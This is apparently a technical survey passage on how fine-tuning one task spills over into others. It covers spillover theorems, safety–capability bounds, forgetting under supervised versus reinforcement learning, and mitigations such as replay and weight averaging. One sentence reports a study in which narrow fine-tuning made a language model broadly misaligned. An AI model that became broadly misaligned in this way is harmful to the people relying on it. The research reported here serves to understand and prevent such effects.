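A model with two weights shows how training on one input can change the output for another, and why it need not. Suppose the output for an input (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and fine-tuning has to raise the output for (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, which also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 0.75 from the second would have the same effect on the training input and none on the other. Gradient descent doesn't find this harmless update because the other input isn't in the training data. The harmless update is also larger (length 1.25 rather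 than 1), so a penalty on the size of weight changes would not favour it.

### When a local edit must change other predictions

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extended this argument to nonlinear networks. They wanted to explain cases such as a model that learned archaic bird names from a few examples and then took on a 19th-century persona in answers that had nothing to do with birds. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some evaluation distribution:

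spillover = ½ E‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

An improvement counts as much as a loss, so spillover is broader than forgetting.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on spillover. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at the fine-tuning examples, span the tangent space, a set of directions in weight space. The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much the evaluation outputs respond to movement in those directions. To a first approximation, a step of length one in any of them changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ (as a root mean square). The proof has three steps.

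1. Fitting the new examples requires some movement. If r is the size of the initial errors on those examples and σ is the most that a step of length one can change the outputs there, the weights must move a distance of roughly r/σ or more.
2. Gradient descent builds its update from the derivatives at the fine-tuning examples, so nearly all of the movement stays in the tangent space if the weights don't move far.
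3. Movement in the tangent space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ per unit of distance.

Spillover is therefore at least a constant times (γr/σ)². In the two-weight example, γ is 0.6, r and σ are both 1, and the spillover is ½ × 0.6², or 0.18.

The theorem applies to gradient descent on squared error with far fewer fine-tuning examples than weights. The network must also behave almost linearly near its starting point, and the examples must be sufficiently independent of one another. Language models are usually trained on log-likelihoods or rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

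Because γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space, the bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. The bound is zero if any direction has no effect on the evaluation outputs, which always happens when there are two or more fine-tuning examples and only one evaluation input. The theorem can therefore show that training must affect a broad population of prompts, but usually not that it must affect a particular prompt.

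Training can avoid spillover by updating the weights in directions that don't affect other tasks. Some older methods for learning tasks in sequence, for example, remove the part of each update that would interfere with earlier tasks. Another option is to include examples from the other population in training. When Awasthi and colleagues did this with a small attention network, the network fitted both populations well, so the spillover did not come from a lack of capacity.

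In their experiments with linear models and small networks, spillover rose with the number of input directions that the two populations shared. Penalising changes to the weights made those changes much smaller, but spillover was still large when the populations shared many directions. Spillover also grew as the evaluation inputs moved further from the fine-tuning inputs, which they took as evidence that spillover does not depend on similarity between inputs. That test is less convincing for the linear model, because the more distant inputs were also larger, and larger inputs magnify the effect of any change in the weights.

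Awasthi and colleagues did not test language models, so their explanation of the bird-name case is only plausible. *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision* studies a related case, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model broadly misaligned. It reports that fine-tuning on a limited amount of alignment data was not enough to prevent this.

### What the safety–capability theorems bound

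A second theory concerns models that developers train to behave safely and then fine-tune for a particular task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how much safety and task performance such a model can lose. It measures each loss by how far the model's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value.

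In the first method they study, developers minimise the task loss plus λ times the loss on a set of safety examples, which may differ from the original safety data. The safety gap is then at most a term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms for the mismatch between the two sets of safety data. The task gap is at most

λ Σ s(x) D(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

where the sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data, and s(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data. If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the safety examples cost nothing in task performance.

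The theorems set upper limits on the losses, so despite the paper's title they don't prove that any loss must occur. The proof for the task gap compares the trained model with one that gives the task answers to task prompts and the safety answers to all others. It assumes that the network can represent both sets of answers at once, as it could if it stored a separate table for every prompt. That assumption leaves out interference through shared weights, which is the most likely cause of losses between unrelated prompts. The proof for the safety gap needs a lower limit on the probability of every answer, but the stated assumption gives only an upper limit.

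Two datasets unavoidably conflict when they pair the same prompt with different responses. Suppose the safety data contains a refusal of a request, the task data contains a compliant response to it, and both examples have equal weight. The best model then gives each response half the time, with a log loss of 0.69 nats on each example. Adding capacity can't lower the average loss any further, because the probabilities of the two responses can't sum to more than 1.

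In the second method, developers keep the weights within a distance ε of the safe model's. The safety gap can then grow by at most Lε, where L limits how quickly the safety loss changes near the starting point. The task gap falls by at least g²/(2L′), where g is the size of the task loss's gradient and L′ limits its curvature. The second result also requires ε to be at least g/L′, a condition the theorem omits. If ε were zero, for example, the weights couldn't change, so the model couldn't improve.

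Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. In place of safety data they used Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, so the experiments measured how well the model kept its general instruction-following, not whether it refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning on code edits, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, left the smallest task gap. Limiting how far the weights could move kept the loss on Orca low, but the model learned less than when they mixed in Orca examples.

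### Forgetting and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task, covering knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

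Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other scores nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the other scores much more, especially after training on mathematics. The SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, so SFT trained the model to write like another model, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own outputs.

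To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in this forgetting each quantity explained. π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and π is the model afterwards.

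| Quantity | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| D(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve when plotted against the first quantity. In the language models, that quantity explained 71% of the variation. The weak results for weight changes fit the geometric argument that an update's direction matters as well as its length.

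Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depended on the training method or on the distribution being learned. Of the distributions over labels that are always correct, they computed the one closest to the original model, which is the filtered distribution from the second section. SFT on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training method.

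Another experiment on the science task tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from penalising wrong answers. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that did use wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. The advantage therefore came from learning from the model's own samples.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the name "RL's Razor" for the principle that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those close to the original model. They also proved that policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy, assuming that training repeatedly filters the model's answers and fits the result almost exactly. Ordinary gradient steps don't do this, and they tend to make a common correct answer even more likely relative to a rarer one, while the closest policy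 would keep their relative probabilities the same. The tendency to stay close to the original model is therefore real but approximate, which may be why SFT on the filtered distribution could do better than reinforcement learning.

The link between distance and forgetting is a regularity in how networks learn, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for it. It doesn't follow from probability theory alone, since a model with a separate table for every prompt could move any distance on one task and forget nothing. If the link holds widely, much forgetting is avoidable, because a higher success rate often requires only a small divergence from the original model.

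The link between larger KL divergence and more forgetting has already failed to hold in one setting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the KL divergence of models that had learned new facts by several methods. On one dataset, models with larger divergences tended to forget more on tests of instruction-following and mathematics. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six results, so they are a reason to be cautious about the link but do not refute it.

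### Why imitation can forget more

SFT can preserve old behaviour less well than reinforcement learning does, although it minimises the "mode-covering" forward KL from its training data, which might suggest the opposite. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why. The data for the new task contains only the new behaviour, so covering it can mean taking probability from the old. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, and can shift the part of the model's distribution that deals with the new task without disturbing the rest.

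The textbook's account comes from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which tested it on simple bell-shaped distributions. Supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning when the starting model had a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgot less when the starting model had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved a version of this for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If the two never produce the same output and the old behaviour has a share b of the probability, the forward KL from new data alone is

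log [1/(1 − b)] + a term that doesn't depend on b

The SFT loss is lowest when b, the old behaviour's share of the model's output, is zero, so SFT removes the old behaviour even if the model had learned it perfectly. Reinforcement learning is modelled as minimizing the reverse KL from a target that includes the old behaviour, and the best model gives that behaviour the same share as the target does. If the two behaviours are far apart, learning the new one this way also hardly distorts the old one.

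*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the two objectives differ in target as well as direction. With the same target, both directions would have the same optimum here. The theorem therefore shows that keeping old behaviour in the target matters, but not that the forward direction causes forgetting.

The mixture model also assumes that old and new tasks compete for the same probability. That is true of two ways of answering one prompt, but when tasks have different prompts, training on one can harm the other only through the weights they share. Lambert's textbook describes a navigation experiment that shows such a loss. Models learned to follow directions given as compass points and were then tested on directions given as left and right. Their accuracy per step on the test fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT, but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning.

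### Reinforcement learning forgets too

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons used old or narrow tasks on which forgetting was easy to avoid. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five recent datasets one after another, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the model's average accuracy on the five tasks when each was tested right after training on it, its average on all five at the end, and its average on 11 general benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

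| Training | Straight after each task | After all five tasks | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.5 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Scores fell by 22 points between the first two columns with SFT, 11 with GRPO and 14 with GSPO. Reinforcement learning therefore caused less forgetting than SFT, as *RL's Razor* also found, but it still caused a good deal.

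Luo and colleagues blame the prompts on which the KL penalty is measured. Training usually computes the penalty on the new task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old ones. They proved that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token, it still allows a drop of 0.71. Adding the usual penalty to GRPO raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% on this model, but did not help consistently across the three model sizes they tested.

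A model can also forget while it trains on a single, fixed set of problems. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) recorded the best success rate a model had reached so far on each test problem. The model's net improvement is its gain up to those best rates minus what it has since lost. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the average gain was 28.2 points and the average loss was 17.5, for a net improvement of about 10.7 points. Measurement noise can inflate both the gain and the loss, but it largely cancels in the difference.

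Shen and colleagues traced part of the loss to changes in the model during training. GRPO learns from problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. As the model improves, those problems change, and so do its answers. They saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled, so that only the order differed. Models trained in the original order lost more of their earlier gains in all six settings. They also had a lower pass@64 in five of them, with Llama 3.2 3B falling to 71.2% on programming problems, compared with 77.6% after shuffled training. This effect of order could help explain why, during RLVR, models lose the ability to solve some problems that they rarely solved before.

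### From the alignment tax to current models

In 2021 and 2022, researchers called a loss of general ability from alignment training an "alignment tax". OpenAI met it in InstructGPT, an early family of models trained with RLHF, which got worse at some public language benchmarks. As Lambert's textbook describes, OpenAI responded by adding a second term to the RLHF objective:

average penalised reward + c × average log-probability of pretraining text

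The second term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary documents, and c sets its weight.

More recent results don't support the claim that fine-tuning generally worsens performance on other tasks. Broad post-training greatly improved Olmo 3 Think's grade-school mathematics in Karouzos and colleagues' study, and ordinary SFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on general benchmarks by only 1.5 points in Li and colleagues' experiments. The large losses in Luo and colleagues' table came from training on five narrow tasks in sequence, which is much harsher than training on the mixed data that developers of general assistants use. Even there, CPO raised the average on general benchmarks by 4.8 points, so learning the five tasks did not require an overall loss.

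### What it costs to protect other abilities

The most direct protection is to keep old material in training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found that in SFT this changes the optimum, so if a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best model shows it a tenth of the time. In their reinforcement learning objective, the optimum already includes the old behaviour, but a small batch may contain no examples of it. If 2% of samples show the old behaviour, a batch of 32 will contain none about half the time. Adding old examples, with suitable weights, prevents such gaps without changing the optimum.

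Shen and colleagues added some of the model's own earlier successes to each step of reinforcement learning, favouring problems it had recently solved less often. The table shows four of their eight comparisons.

| Task and model | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, with replay | Pass@64, standard | Pass@64, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
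| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.4 | 41.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

Pass@64 rose in all eight comparisons, and pass@1 fell in only one, by 0.9 points. On the number puzzles, the standard run had stopped learning because it no longer produced correct answers to problems it had forgotten. Replay kept correct answers to those problems in the training data. With replay, the models reached lower peaks on most tasks but kept more of what they gained. The extra examples also add computation to each step.

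CPO needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them. Compared with GSPO, it lowered accuracy straight after training by only 0.3 points and raised final accuracy by 11.4 points. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, which again suggests that it matters which weights change. Some scores still fell, even though the average over all benchmarks rose. The score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, dropped from 68.2 to 49.4.

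LoRA, the standard low-rank method, instead restricts the form of the change by writing the update to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, but the restricted update can still affect other tasks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. It made two Llama models safer but consistently lowered their accuracy on the four tasks they had trained on. Results for Qwen models were less consistent, and for one model trained on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

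Weight averaging blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. If the network's outputs change nearly linearly between the two, an equal blend keeps about half of every change, wanted or unwanted. Spillover falls to about a quarter, because it depends on the square of the unwanted change. The balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy elsewhere can be better than this suggests, because an answer may stay correct when its score falls slightly. But averaging cannot remove an unwanted change while keeping all of the wanted one, unless the network is far from linear.

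Many other precautions may have the same limitation. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that, under fixed training conditions, runs on a narrow task followed the same curve relating task loss to general ability. Many methods meant to stabilise training mainly changed how fast a run moved along that curve, so stopping earlier would achieve much the same.
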